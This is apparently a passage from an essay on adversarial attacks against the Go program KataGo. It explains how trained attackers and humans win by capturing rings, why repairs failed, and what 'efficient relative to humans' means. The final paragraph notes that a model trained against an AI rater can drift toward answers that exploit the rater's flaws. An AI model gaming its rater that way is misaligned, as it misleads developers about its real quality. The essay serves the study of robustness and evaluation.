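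The adversary wins with one manoeuvre. Early in the game, it places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In the game that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. They think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way to do it.

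For most of such a game, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before. To check that the ring was responsible, the researchers took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the true score by at most a point and left the best moves the same, but it dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo.

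People can exploit the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program that was the top-ranked bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading Go programs.

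A professional who replaced KataGo's moves in normal games would almost certainly have made it weaker. But someone who knew about the rings could have looked at one of these positions, ignored the 99% estimate and played the move that saved the game. She could also have explained in advance why her override was correct.

In ring positions, people who had learned the pattern could predict KataGo's errors far better than its own estimates could. Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would already have corrected any error a human could foresee therefore doesn't apply to every program that is superhuman at one task.

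### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer responded quickly, and from December 2022 started a small fraction of the program's training games (0.08% at first) from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won, even when KataGo searched very little. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

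Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. One of their aims was a program that makes no mistakes humans could easily correct, which is close to efficiency relative to human players. For the second defence, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the old kind judged groups too locally to cope with large rings. They then trained new attackers against each:

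| Defence in Tseng and colleagues | Won by the attacker at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- |
| Extra training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different neural network | 78% |

All three attackers captured rings. To a human, their attacks differ only slightly and are no harder to defend against than the original. A human expert could also carry out the attacks on the KataGo of May 2024 and on the new network. The flaw therefore doesn't come from the old kind of network alone, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning by self-play causes it.

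A different attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 visits by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it.

The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Developers can also easily block any one attack once they have examples of it. But a program trained to resist one ring may still misjudge the next, so developers have to keep finding new examples. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks faster, training against a varied population of opponents, and updating the program while someone is attacking it. There seems to be no defence published in 2025 or 2026 that withstands newly trained attackers, although current versions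 of KataGo may be harder to beat than those of 2024.

More search doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

### Normal games and sought positions

Finding the weakness took a lot of computing. Training the second adversary used about 14% as much as training KataGo had, and required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position. Professionals had been studying with KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. The result therefore shows that KataGo was inefficient relative to people with computers and access to the program, but not that a professional in 2021 could have predicted the same error from her own knowledge of Go.

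Once the researchers had published the pattern, a player who learned it could use it against the program. Even if the program had not changed, it was no longer efficient relative to that player. A claim that an AI is efficient relative to human experts therefore needs to specify a date as well as a domain.

The choice of domain matters because large rings are rare in normal play. Suppose KataGo's misjudgement of a ring decides one normal game in 10,000. If professionals overrode its moves in 1,000 normal games, the chance that any of those games would contain the error is less than 10%. Their overrides would fail on average, and even a careful search of the records would probably not find a class of good ones. But an opponent who steers towards a ring can produce the error in most games.

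So three claims about KataGo that sound similar need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | KataGo before the repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It plays better than people on average | Results of normal games | True |
| Ordinary overrides make it weaker | Experts replacing its moves in normal games | Almost certainly true |
| People can't predict its errors | A deliberate search for positions that it misjudges | False, once people knew about the rings |

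KataGo may have been efficient relative to nearly everyone if the domain is normal games between players who aren't trying to build rings, but it wasn't if the domain includes games against any opponent. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so their result doesn't imply that present-day chess engines have a flaw of this size. The drawn correspondence games don't rule one out either, because players who rely on similar engines may seldom reach the positions those engines misjudge.

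How much sought positions matter outside games depends on whether anyone gains from an AI's mistakes. Patients with internal bleeding don't manipulate their blood pressure to mislead a risk score. But when a company trains a model to score well with an AI rater, the training can push the model towards answers the rater overrates. Answers that exploit a flaw in the rater, as the ring does in Go, may then come up far more often than a test on ordinary answers would suggest.
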